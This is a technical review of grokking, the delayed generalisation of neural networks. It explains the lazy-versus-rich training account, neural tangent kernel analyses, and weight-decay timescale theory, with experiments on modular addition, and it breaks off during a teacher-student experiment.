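# Feature learning and representational change as neural networks move from memorisation to generalisation

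## From memorising to generalising: the phenomenon and the basic terms

In grokking, a neural network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples (the training set) closer to the correct answers (the labels). Accuracy on other examples, called test accuracy, is what matters when the network is used. Usually training and test accuracy rise more or less together, or test accuracy falls back once the network starts fitting chance patterns in the training set (overfitting). In grokking, the network fits the training set first, stays near chance on other examples for a long time, and then learns to answer almost all of them correctly.

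Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to complete tables of binary operations by outputting a ∘ b when given a and b. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights. In their best-known run the operation was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The table excludes division by zero, so it has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained the network on a random half of these and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

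Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The plateau is the stretch between fitting the training data and the rise in test accuracy. For most of the plateau, the test loss, a continuous measure of error, got worse. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began to fall. At step 10,000, the run would have looked like ordinary overfitting.

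The delay before generalisation depends strongly on the size of the training set. On a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Long plateaus occurred near the smallest training set from which the network could still generalise in the time allowed. With plenty of data, the training and test accuracy curves stayed close together, and there was little or no grokking. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

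### Modular addition as the running example

Most later work uses an even simpler table, (a + b) mod p, where p is a prime number. The table has p² entries, so a researcher can list them all and test the network on every pair left out of training. The test pairs come from the same table as the training pairs, so unfamiliar kinds of input can't explain a failure. The correct rule is also known, so researchers can look for signs of it inside the network.

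Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates the gap between memorising and generalising with addition modulo 5. The training set has three pairs: (1, 2) gives 3, (1, 4) gives 0 and (3, 4) gives 2. A lookup table of these answers and the rule of addition modulo 5 both have zero training error, so training error alone is not enough to distinguish them. For the unseen pair (2, 4), the rule gives the correct answer, 1, but the lookup table has no stored answer.

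The most common set-up comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. It fitted those pairs early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They also worked out the trained network's algorithm, which computes the sum using sines and cosines of the inputs. Researchers can therefore compare every earlier stage of training with a known end point. However, Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

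### Weights, representations and features

A typical network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and, except at the output, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The vector of activations produced by each layer before the output is a representation of the input. In this report, "representation" means the one from the last layer before the output, unless another layer is specified.

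The encoder is the part of the network up to and including the last hidden layer, and it maps an input x to a vector h(x). The readout is the final linear map V, so the network's output is V h(x). Each coordinate of h(x) is a function of the input computed by one hidden unit, and this function is called a feature. For modular addition, a feature that depends only on (a + b) mod p is useful. A readout can also fit the training labels by combining enough units that each respond to an arbitrary set of pairs (a, b), though these are not useful features. Feature learning means that the functions computed by the hidden units change, as opposed to a reweighting of functions fixed at the start.

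The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …), and measures their overall size. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step. In the common version, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the strength of the decay, and adds the usual correction from the training error. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step. At that rate, a weight that received no correction from the training error would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay is therefore one reason a network can keep changing after its training error is almost gone, but it cannot be the only one, because the million-step run on division used no weight decay.

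### The lazy and rich regimes

How much do the features change in training? In some networks, hardly at all, and the mathematics of that case is simple. Let f(w, x) be one output of a network with weights w on input x, and let w₀ be the weights at the start. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w, so the entries of the gradient act as a fixed set of features and training only changes the coefficient on each one.

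The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by these gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

Its meaning shows up in a single training step. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors, and write rᵢ for the network's output on training example xᵢ minus the label. Gradient descent changes the weights by −η Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(w₀, xᵢ). Put that change into the linearised formula, and the output on any input x moves by

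−η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ.

An error on one training example changes the output on another example in proportion to the kernel value between them. In arithmetic modulo 5, the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same sum, and (2, 4) has a different one. If the initial kernel value between (1, 4) and (2, 3) is no larger than that between (1, 4) and (2, 4), fitting (1, 4) doesn't particularly help with (2, 3). With such a kernel, the network can fit every training pair and still fail on the rest.

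Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the term lazy training for the case where the real network and its linearised version follow nearly the same path until training stops. This happens when the loss can fall a long way before the gradients change noticeably. One way to cause it is to multiply the network's output by a large constant α. The weights then need to move only a distance of order 1/α to produce the right outputs, so the features barely change. Large initial weights and very wide layers can have the same effect. In the lazy regime, the NTK stays nearly fixed and the network behaves as a linear model in its weights. The encoder's weights still move, but not far enough to alter what the hidden units compute.

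In the rich regime, the features and the NTK change during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the kernel as evolving towards the target function, which helps most when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that if a wide network is to train stably and without idle layers, the only free choice is how far each update moves the hidden representations. The relative size of that movement shrinks as layers get wider in the lazy regime, but not in the rich regime. Networks of finite width vary smoothly between the two. A network can also change regime during training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that grokking occurs when a network moves from the lazy to the rich regime late in training.

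### Three events behind two curves

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) use a model simple enough to solve to show that fitting the training labels, acquiring a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy can each happen at a different time. A plot of training and test accuracy can instead suggest that the network memorises, then learns the feature, and generalises as a result.

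The data have labels of +1 or −1. One input coordinate, the core feature, equals the label times a small number ε, so it determines the label perfectly. The other d coordinates are random noise. The model multiplies each noise coordinate by a coefficient and the core feature by a product of two weights. The core feature's total contribution, θ, starts near 0 and should end at 1. In one experiment there were 400 training examples and 395 noise coordinates. With nearly as many free coefficients as examples, the model can quickly come close to reproducing any labels from noise alone. θ grows slowly because the core feature's signal is faint. When there are too few noise coordinates to fit every training label, the plateau before the model learns the core feature has a length proportional to 1/ε.

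In this model, test accuracy can lag behind the growth of the core feature because it depends on the ratio of θ to the norm of the noise coefficients, and that norm is large when d is close to the number of examples. Gning and Dohmatob's formulas imply that with 395 noise coordinates and no weight decay, a core feature at half its final strength yields a test accuracy of only about 54%, close to chance. To reach 95% accuracy, θ must reach about 0.94. A researcher who tracked only test accuracy would therefore conclude that the model learned the feature much later than it did.

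The model doesn't show how features are built, because its core feature is present in the input from the start and training only has to amplify it. A network that learns modular addition has to build its features first, so it is, if anything, more important to measure features and accuracy separately in that case.

### Why accuracy can jump while the network changes smoothly

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the network gives the right answer the highest score. Zhao points out that the probability of the right answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test case while accuracy stayed at zero, if some wrong answer remained slightly more probable each time. A little more of the same smooth change would then make every case correct. In modular addition, many cases may well become correct together, because the network uses the same few features for every pair of numbers. Plotting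 the curves on a logarithmic axis also makes the change look more sudden. The rise in accuracy in the division run looks abrupt on such an axis, but it began after step 100,000 and ended near step one million, so it took up most of the run.

Thresholds are only part of the explanation. The test loss has no threshold, yet in Nanda and colleagues' main run it also stayed flat until about epoch 9,400 and then dropped. The generalising algorithm was already taking shape from about epoch 1,400, according to progress measures, which are quantities computed from the network's internals that change smoothly before the jump. They suggest that the remaining memorisation kept spoiling the outputs for unseen pairs until weight decay removed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier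 checkpoints. This makes the measures much more useful for describing a plateau afterwards than for predicting when it will end.

### Representation or weights

The network therefore changes during the plateau in ways that the accuracy curves don't show, and researchers disagree about how best to describe the change. Any change in the representation involves a change in the weights, since the weights determine the representation. But a summary of the weights can change while a summary of the representation stays the same, and vice versa. For example, if a hidden unit passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every output of the network the same but generally changes the weight norm. Two networks with equal norms can also compute entirely different features.

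One group of explanations attributes the delay in generalisation to the weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) locates overfitted solutions at large weight norms and attributes the delay to the time the norm takes to fall. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also argues that the norm causes the delay. The other group focuses on the representation. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on modular addition that grokked while its weight norm was rising, and *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that inputs with the same answer begin to cluster in the representation before test accuracy changes. Researchers still have to settle which description accounts for the length of the delay, and whether changing the representation while holding the norm fixed, or the reverse, changes when the network generalises.

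## Fitting the data with the features the network starts with

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by the difference in speed between fitting the training set and learning features. A network that starts in the lazy regime can fit its training set quickly by reweighting its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the fit doesn't carry over to new examples. The features change much more slowly, and test error falls only once they match the task.

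The early part of this account has a precise form. Adding up the gradient steps of a lazy network gives its output as a sum with one term for each training example:

f(x) = f(w₀, x) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

With squared error, gradient descent adjusts the coefficients cᵢ until the outputs on the training set equal the labels. This is kernel regression with the initial NTK. In this regime, the weights can move only along combinations of the initial gradients, one per training example. Better features generally need weights that these movements can't reach, so the network learns them only after the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

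On this theory, a long delay occurs only if training starts in the lazy regime, the initial NTK matches the labels poorly, and the training set is of intermediate size. With too few examples the network never learns the right features, and with very many the test loss falls along with the training loss.

### A two-layer model that groks

To vary these conditions separately, Kumar and colleagues built a small regression problem. The input x has D coordinates, each of them Gaussian noise with variance 1/D. The network has N hidden units and computes

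f(w, x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The label is y(x) = ½(β* · x)², so it depends on the input only along the direction β*. The readout weights stay fixed at 1, and training changes only the vectors wᵢ. Plain gradient descent without weight decay produces grokking here, and the weight norm rises while it happens.

The constant α sets how lazy the network is. Kumar and colleagues pair it with a learning rate proportional to 1/α², so the output initially changes at the same speed for any α, while the weights move at a speed proportional to 1/α. A larger α therefore slows the change in the features without delaying the early fall in training loss. They also subtract the network's initial output, which would otherwise be very large at large α.

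The constant ε sets how well the initial features suit the task. At ε = 0, every hidden unit is linear and the network can't represent the quadratic target. When ε is small but nonzero, the network can represent the target, but its initial features are almost entirely linear.

Two summaries of the weights determine everything the network computes: the average weight vector w̄, and the D × D matrix M, which is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the hidden units. In terms of these,

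f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀM x.

The NTK follows from the gradient of φ(wᵢ · x) with respect to wᵢ, which is (1 + ε wᵢ · x)x. Take the inner product of the gradients at x and x′ and average over the units. In a wide network with random initial weights, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix, which leaves (up to a constant factor)

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

### The range of sample sizes

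The amount of data kernel regression needs to learn the target with this kernel depends on its eigenvalues. A function g is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if the average of K(x, x′)g(x) over inputs x equals λg(x′). Lazy training removes error along g at a rate proportional to λ, and as a rule of thumb kernel regression needs about 1/λ examples to learn g.

For a single coordinate xᵢ, the average of (x · x′)xᵢ is x′ᵢ/D, so linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D. For a product xᵢxⱼ of two different coordinates, two terms in the expansion of (x · x′)² remain after averaging and each contributes 1/D², so the eigenvalue is 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 0.25, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.0000125, so lazy training learns linear functions 800 times as fast as quadratic ones.

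Linear functions don't help fit this target, because it has the same value at x and −x and so has zero correlation with every linear function. The kernel learns the part of the target proportional to |x|² fairly quickly, from about D examples. But in high dimension |x|² is nearly constant, and this part accounts for only 1/D of the variance in the labels. Fitting nearly all the rest requires knowing the direction β*.

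A network that learns features can find β* from a number of examples proportional to D. Features are therefore necessary, and learnable, when the number of training examples P lies well above D and well below 1/λ for quadratic functions. The main text of Kumar and colleagues gives that eigenvalue as 2ε/D², which makes the window

D ≪ P ≪ D²/(2ε),

or between 100 and 20,000 examples for D = 100 and ε = 0.25. Their appendix derives 2ε²/D², in agreement with the calculation above, and that puts the upper end at 80,000.

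Both upper figures are probably too high for labels without noise. Linear and quadratic functions of 100 inputs have 5,150 coefficients in total. Fitting 5,150 generic examples exactly determines all of them, so a wide lazy network that does this must have found the target. With enough training time, the window therefore ends at around D²/2 examples whatever ε is, and a small ε mostly slows the fitting.

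The window is the range where generalisation depends on new features, which is not quite the same as the range where generalisation is delayed. In one set of runs, the network never generalised with 50 examples and grokked with 120. With 500, its test loss fell together with its training loss. A linear function is less able to fit chance patterns when there is more data, so the network has less early overfitting to undo.

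### Three parts of the test loss

Because the model is so simple, Kumar and colleagues could split its test loss exactly into three terms:

- variance error: ¼(|β*|²/D − (αε/D) Tr M)²
- misalignment error: (1/(2D²)) ‖αεM − β*β*ᵀ‖²
- power in linear functions: (α²/D)|w̄|²

Here Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and the double bars in the misalignment error denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. All three terms are zero when w̄ = 0 and M = β*β*ᵀ/(αε). Every hidden unit's weights then lie along β*, and the positive and negative multiples of β* cancel in the average.

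Suppose |β*|² = D and the network outputs zero everywhere. Its test loss is 0.75, of which 0.25 is variance error and 0.5 is misalignment error. Tr M is the squared weight norm divided by N, so changing the weight norm alone can remove the variance error. If M stays proportional to the identity during this change, the misalignment error falls only from 0.5 to 0.495 for D = 100. Removing the remaining misalignment error requires turning the weights towards β*.

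In a run that groks, the first change is a rise in the power in linear functions. The network uses the strong linear part of its initial kernel to fit the training labels, and since no linear function helps on new inputs, the test loss rises above its starting value. At around 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights begin to align with β*. The misalignment error then drops, the linear power shrinks back towards zero, and the test loss falls. Judging by the eigenvalues, the variance error should fall well before the misalignment error, because it depends on the |x|² part of the target, which the initial kernel can learn much sooner. The network trained on 50 examples failed because its linear power never goes away.

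### Changing laziness and initial alignment

Raising α at fixed ε steadily lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. A small α also gave a lower final test loss. In the limit of very large α, the network keeps performing kernel regression on its poor initial features and never does well.

The size of the initial weights had the same effect. The relative movement of the weights and the final test loss both depended on σ²α, where σ is the scale of the initial weights, so doubling the initial weights was about equivalent to quadrupling α. Kumar and colleagues think this is why earlier work had linked grokking to large initial weights, which make the network lazy.

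Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, but networks with a smaller ε, and so worse initial features, ended up with a lower test loss. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance that the weights must move to fit labels y is about yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is now the matrix of kernel values between training examples. If y is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, this is |y|²/λ, so cutting λ by a factor of 100 makes the weights move ten times as far. The linear approximation is likely to fail over such a distance. A network with bad initial features therefore has to learn new ones, while one with fairly good features can fit the data without doing so.

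An experiment with artificial labels shows that this only works up to a point. Kumar and colleagues kept the same kind of network, Gaussian inputs and α, but used as labels the eigenvector of the initial NTK matrix with the j-th largest eigenvalue. With j = 1, the labels matched the kernel as well as possible, and the network generalised immediately. With j = 70, it grokked. With j = 100, it fitted the training set but never generalised, although more data helped on hard labels of this kind.

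Changing the labels changes the task, so this experiment can't separate poor alignment from other sources of difficulty. Another of their tests kept the task fixed and added a small amount of the known solution to the random initial weights. The early rise in test loss disappeared. The change also lowers the initial loss slightly, but such a small reduction seems unlikely to remove the rise unless the initial features were the problem. For tasks without an adjustable ε, they used kernel–label alignment to measure how well the initial NTK matched the labels.

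### A threshold for finding the feature

The window above gives only orders of magnitude. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate a sharp lower limit for almost the same task. Their labels are y = (θ* · x)², the same target up to a constant factor. This is a form of phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements that have lost its sign. Their simplest network is a single hidden unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth function that passes on large positive values and suppresses negative ones. They let the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together and look for the ratio n/d at which gradient descent starts to find θ*.

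In any fixed number of early steps, the unit's weights only overfit, gaining essentially no correlation with θ* when d is large. The gradient then becomes small, and what happens next depends on the curvature of the training loss, described by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and a small movement in that direction grows with further training. Above the threshold, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose direction correlates with θ*, so following the curvature leads to the right feature. Below the threshold, none of the directions at the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum carries any information about θ*.

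The threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension for the GeLU unit and about 3.6 for a bounded activation that is close to quadratic near zero. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5, so a GeLU unit trained from a random start needs about twelve times as much data. Montanari and Wang checked the predicted thresholds with 60 training runs for each combination of sample size and dimension, at dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000. The share of runs that found θ* jumped from near zero to near one around the predicted values.

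The delay grows as the amount of data falls towards the threshold. With d = 5,000, the GeLU unit learned nothing useful at 5 examples per dimension. At 10 it generalised after about 300 steps, and at 15 after about 100. At 50 it learned quickly, with almost no gap between training and test loss. Close to the threshold, the informative eigenvalue is barely separated from the others, so the curvature takes longer to move the weights in the right direction. Power and colleagues' permutation tables showed a similar pattern.

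Montanari and Wang prove their threshold for the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The claim that it also governs feature learning, which happens much later, is a hypothesis supported by their simulations. The threshold's value depends on the loss, the learning rate and the network. With five hidden units, the jump in simulations came at about 3.5. The early stage also doesn't have to be lazy, since the unit's weights can change a lot without turning towards θ*. The result is therefore better evidence that late feature learning causes the drop in test error than that the network must first behave like a kernel method.

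### MNIST and the transformer

Kumar and colleagues also varied α in settings where others had already found grokking. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, *Omnigrok* had produced a delay by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept the enlarged weights and lowered α. The delay shrank, then disappeared at α = 0.0001. This is evidence against the view that a large initial norm causes the delay on its own, because the initial norm was the same in every run.

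They got a similar result when one network had to copy the outputs of another, but that case is less convincing. The labels there are continuous, so someone has to choose how close an output must be to count as correct. The same run appears to grok under some thresholds but not others, and its training and test losses fall together.

Their experiment on the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues is the most direct link to modular addition. The delay almost disappeared at α = 0.15. Changes in α and weight decay could also offset each other. With α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the network grokked. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then also raising α to 1.4 brought it back. This is what one would expect if weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime and a larger α keeps it in.

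However, the transformer result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradients by roughly α, and the division cancels this out. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that correcting for α with a learning rate proportional to 1/α² therefore changes the actual size of the steps. It also changes how much weight decay shrinks the weights at each step. At α = 0.15, both would be about 44 times as large as at α = 1.

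Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay alone sped up generalisation. When they set the learning rate by the 1/α² rule, they saw the same trend as Kumar and colleagues. When they held the learning rate constant, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalised sooner. They attribute the reversal to the loss function, in which α also controls how sharply the output probabilities favour the top answer. Changing α in this transformer therefore changes more than laziness.

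Kumar and colleagues had compared the transformer with its linearised version. The two losses separated early in training, though a long lazy phase should have kept them together, and the transformer still grokked. They conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning, and that grokking under adaptive optimisers remains poorly understood. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that the representation improves slowly from early in training on several standard grokking tasks.

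### Delays without new features, and the length of the delay

Generalisation can be delayed even when a model's features don't change. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves that a model with a fixed kernel can take arbitrarily long to generalise after its training loss has become low. This happens because the model learns different components at different speeds. The error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), where t is training time. Suppose that a component with λ = 0.001 makes up 1% of the initial training loss but most of the test error, and that everything else has λ = 1. By t = 10, the training loss has fallen to about 1% of its initial value, but the test error has barely changed and won't become small until t reaches 1,000 or more. Amir also constructs cases in which the delay grows without limit while the jump in test accuracy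 becomes more abrupt, again with no change in the features. To attribute a delay to feature learning, researchers therefore have to show that the features or the kernel changed, as the alignment of M with β* does in the two-layer model.

The theory of Kumar and colleagues also gives no formula for when a network leaves the lazy regime, and no exact sample size at which grokking begins, though it does explain why raising α or lowering ε lengthens the delay. Later work covers some special cases. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Lyu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broad class of networks makes a sharp transition out of the kernel regime if it starts with large weights and trains with small weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the delay for networks with squared error and weight decay. In the grokking regime, it is proportional to 1/(ηλ),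 where η is the learning rate and λ now stands for the strength of the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should double the delay.

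## How leftover error and weight decay keep changing the features

Gradient descent doesn't stop when training accuracy reaches 100%, because the training loss is usually still above zero. With squared error, each training example moves the weights in proportion to its residual, the network's output minus the label. If every residual were exactly zero and there were no weight decay, the weights, and therefore the features, would stop changing. The two-layer model of Kumar and colleagues had no weight decay, so its late feature learning had to come from the small training error that remained. When weight decay is used, it keeps pulling the outputs away from the labels, so some error always remains. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues use this leftover error to explain the delay in generalisation.

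### The error that weight decay leaves

Their theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^D for some fixed D. For example, ReLU units pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms has D = 2, because each output is a sum of products of two weights and an input. If weight decay shrinks all the weights at a rate λ, it shrinks the outputs at a rate Dλ.

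Let y be the vector of labels on the training set, σ the vector of residuals and K the matrix of NTK values between training examples. The outputs are σ + y. When the training steps are very small,

dσ/dt = −Kσ − Dλ(σ + y).

The first term is the usual fitting of the data, and the second is the shrinkage from weight decay. If K stays fixed, σ settles where the two terms cancel. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λ, that happens at

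σ = −Dλ/(Λ + Dλ) · y.

The network fails to produce a fraction Dλ/(Λ + Dλ) of the label. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, this fraction is about 2% (0.02/1.02) where Λ = 1 and about 67% (0.02/0.03) where Λ = 0.01. The initial features fit the strong directions almost completely, and most of the leftover error lies in the directions they represent badly. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because it depends only on which output is highest.

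The λ in these formulas is the optimiser's weight decay divided by the constant that multiplies the squared errors in the loss. Standard software averages the squared error over all examples and outputs, which makes that constant tiny. In one run by Pracher and colleagues, a weight decay of 0.000025 corresponded to λ = 2.88, so a weight decay that looks negligible can leave a lot of error.

### How the error changes the kernel

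In a real network, the NTK, K, changes during training because updating the weights also changes the gradients it is built from. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) describes this change with a chain of equations. The residual changes K through a similar kernel with three inputs, which changes through one with four inputs, and so on.

Pracher and colleagues keep the first step of this chain and follow a single direction in the space of training outputs. For modular addition, they choose a Fourier component of the correct table, built from sines and cosines at one frequency. Let Λ now be the strength of the kernel along this direction, and let σ and y be the residual and the label along it. For D = 2,

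dσ/dt = −(Λ + 2λ)σ − 2λy

dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λΛ.

The first equation is the earlier one, except that Λ can now change. In the second, the coupling a is the rate at which Λ rises when the weights move to increase the output along this direction. If y is positive, weight decay holds the output below the label, so σ is negative. If a is also positive, the term −aσ makes Λ grow, and a larger Λ removes more of the error. The last term describes how weight decay shrinks the kernel.

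For example, suppose a network has just two weights, v and w, and its output is vw. The output's gradient is (w, v), so Λ = v² + w². A step along this gradient changes Λ at the rate a = 4vw, which is positive if the output already has the right sign and close to zero if the output is close to zero.

In the general case, Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive. Neither homogeneity nor the symmetry of modular addition guarantees this. They also assume that a stays roughly constant during the plateau and that other directions interfere little with the chosen one. They give a formula for calculating a from a training run but report no measured values.

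In *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020) assumed a conjecture about infinitely wide networks and derived that, in the lazy regime, weight decay shrinks every part of the NTK at the same rate, 2λ for D = 2. This is the last term of the second equation without the growth term. Weight decay alone therefore makes the kernel smaller without improving its features, and the growth has to come from the residual acting on a network that isn't in the lazy limit.

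### The equilibrium and the timescale

Setting both rates of change to zero gives one equilibrium with Λ ≥ 0:

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay), with σ* = −2λΛ*/a.

The equilibrium Λ* is stable, so nearby states return to it. If the labels don't depend on a direction, y = 0 and the direction's strength falls to zero. With a = 1, y = 1 and λ = 0.01, Λ* is about 0.99 and the leftover error is about 2%. A direction that started at Λ = 0.01, with two thirds of its label unfitted, would end up almost completely fitted.

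For the time this takes, Pracher and colleagues assume that the error settles much faster than the kernel changes. Then σ stays close to −2λy/(Λ + 2λ), and the second equation becomes

dΛ/dt = 2λ[ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

The right-hand side has a factor of λ, so when λ is small compared with Λ, the time needed is proportional to 1/λ. A smaller λ leaves less error, so the features change more slowly. Converting time into training steps brings in the learning rate η and cancels the constant from the loss, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the optimiser's own weight decay.

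The assumption about speeds is restrictive. In the example above, the error in the weak direction settles at a rate of only 0.03, while that error pushes Λ up at a rate of about 0.67. In a numerical solution of the paired equations from this point, Λ passes 0.9 in about two units of time, although 1/λ is 100. The slow timing holds if Λ is already well above 2λ, where little error is left, or if a is so small that Λ has little room to grow. It doesn't follow for a direction that starts weak, ends strong and has a constant a. So the theory's explanation of why weak directions keep the most error and its derivation of the long delay apply most naturally to different directions.

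### From a growing kernel to a jump in accuracy

Test accuracy can jump while Λ grows smoothly, because the network gets a test pair right only when the pair's margin is above zero. The margin is the output for the correct answer minus the largest output for any other answer. If the margins rise steadily as Λ grows, each pair has its own threshold value of Λ, and test accuracy is the share of pairs whose threshold Λ has passed.

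Suppose the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with centre 0.5 and scale 0.01. Accuracy then rises from about 5% to about 95% as the kernel strength Λ increases by only 0.06, from 0.47 to 0.53. Such closely spaced thresholds are plausible in modular addition because all pairs share Fourier components, but Pracher and colleagues don't measure the thresholds.

### Tests on modular addition

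They did look for changes in the kernel after the network had fitted its data. A network with 256 hidden ReLU units learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs. They averaged its NTK over training examples with the same answer, which gave a 97 × 97 table of similarities between answers, and rescaled the table so that its diagonal entries were 1. A periodic pattern in the table became clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of this time. The table's leading eigenvectors turned into waves across the answers, as the task's Fourier structure would suggest. Other studies of NTK eigenvectors also report a shift towards the task. However, the rescaling removes any overall growth of the kernel, so this result supports a change in structure but doesn't test the predicted rise in Λ.

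To test the timing, they trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates (η) and 90 weight decays (λ). All had the same initial weights and the same 368 training pairs out of 529, and each trained for 24,000 steps. Networks with a small ηλ memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within the run. In one, ηλ was about 0.000029, so 1/(ηλ) was about 35,000 steps, longer than the whole run. Another network, with ηλ about ten times as large, reached 90% test accuracy at step 8,300, or 2.3 times its 1/(ηλ). Among all the networks that eventually generalised, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% followed the predicted scaling. Very strong weight decay disrupted training, and one network reached 95% training accuracy before falling back to 20%.

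The theory also gives a curve for the boundary between networks that memorise and networks that generalise within the 24,000 steps, but it predicts only the curve's shape. Pracher and colleagues fitted four numbers to 53 points on the observed boundary: the starting value of Λ, the value at which the network generalises, the product ay and an overall speed factor. In rescaled units, the fitted starting value is 0.92818 and the threshold is 0.92849, only 0.03% higher. The fitted speed factor makes the transition take about 25 times as long as the equations alone would give. If the fitted values were measurements of the kernel, the network would already have produced over 99.8% of this component on its training set at the start of the slow phase, but Pracher and colleagues treat them as effective values. Even with four fitted numbers, the curve's slope on logarithmic axes at weak decay was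 −0.90, compared with −1.17 for the observed boundary and the −1 expected from 1/λ.

The other boundaries are not independent either. The weight decay above which the network should never generalise, 0.0007, follows from the same fitted numbers and is exactly at the end of the range used in the fit. Pracher and colleagues matched the remaining two boundaries, where networks fail to fit their data and where training becomes unstable, to the results. The grid is therefore good evidence for the 1/(ηλ) scaling but only weakly supports the values of Λ and a.

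A second grid of 1,890 one-block transformers, with 42 learning rates η and 45 weight decays λ, gave similar results on the same task. The networks that generalised took a median of 0.92/(ηλ) steps to reach 80% test accuracy. Attention, biases and normalisation break homogeneity, so the formulas don't strictly apply to these networks, although the residual still appears in the equation for the NTK.

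The 1/(ηλ) delay isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because linear models with fixed features can have it too. Before the term "grokking" was introduced, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari had found that image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent took a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ) to reach their best test accuracy. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) reaches a compatible result in a different way for networks that do learn features, with weight decay acting as the learning rate of feature learning.

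### Improving the kernel early

A more specific prediction is that a network with a larger Λ at the start of the slow phase should generalise sooner. Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 97. They trained a deeper network, the teacher, and used its NTK to compute a table of similarities between answers. They then trained 40 pairs of smaller networks, the students. The two students in each pair had the same initial weights and training data. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one student's loss included an added penalty on the difference between its table and the teacher's. After that, both trained on the same loss.

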